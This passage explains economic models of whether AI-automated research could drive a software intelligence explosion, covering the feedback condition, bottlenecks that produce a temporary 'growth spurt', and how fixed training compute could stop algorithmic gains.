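The Forethought report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, also models research as a combination of human labour, AI capability and compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite it as evidence that past software progress would not have accelerated without the additional feedback from AI capability. They don't choose a specific formula for how the inputs combine, because they think too little is known about the returns to intelligence. They need only the elasticity, which might be measurable without knowing the whole function.

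Even if the condition holds now, it may later fail. Suppose a training process has two parts whose compute requirements add up, so that 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, and AI can improve only the second part. If both parts start equally efficient, unlimited progress on A₂ can at most double A. Growth might accelerate for a while and then stall, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. The same could happen if AI systems improve at narrow tasks such as optimising code but not at the broader work that research also needs.

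Fixed training compute could also stop the feedback. In the model above, better algorithms can replace any amount of compute, but the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms help mainly at large scale. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues consider the rule that capability equals min(A, T)·T, where T is training compute. Once A reaches T, better algorithms add nothing, and capability stays at T² until the developer obtains more compute.
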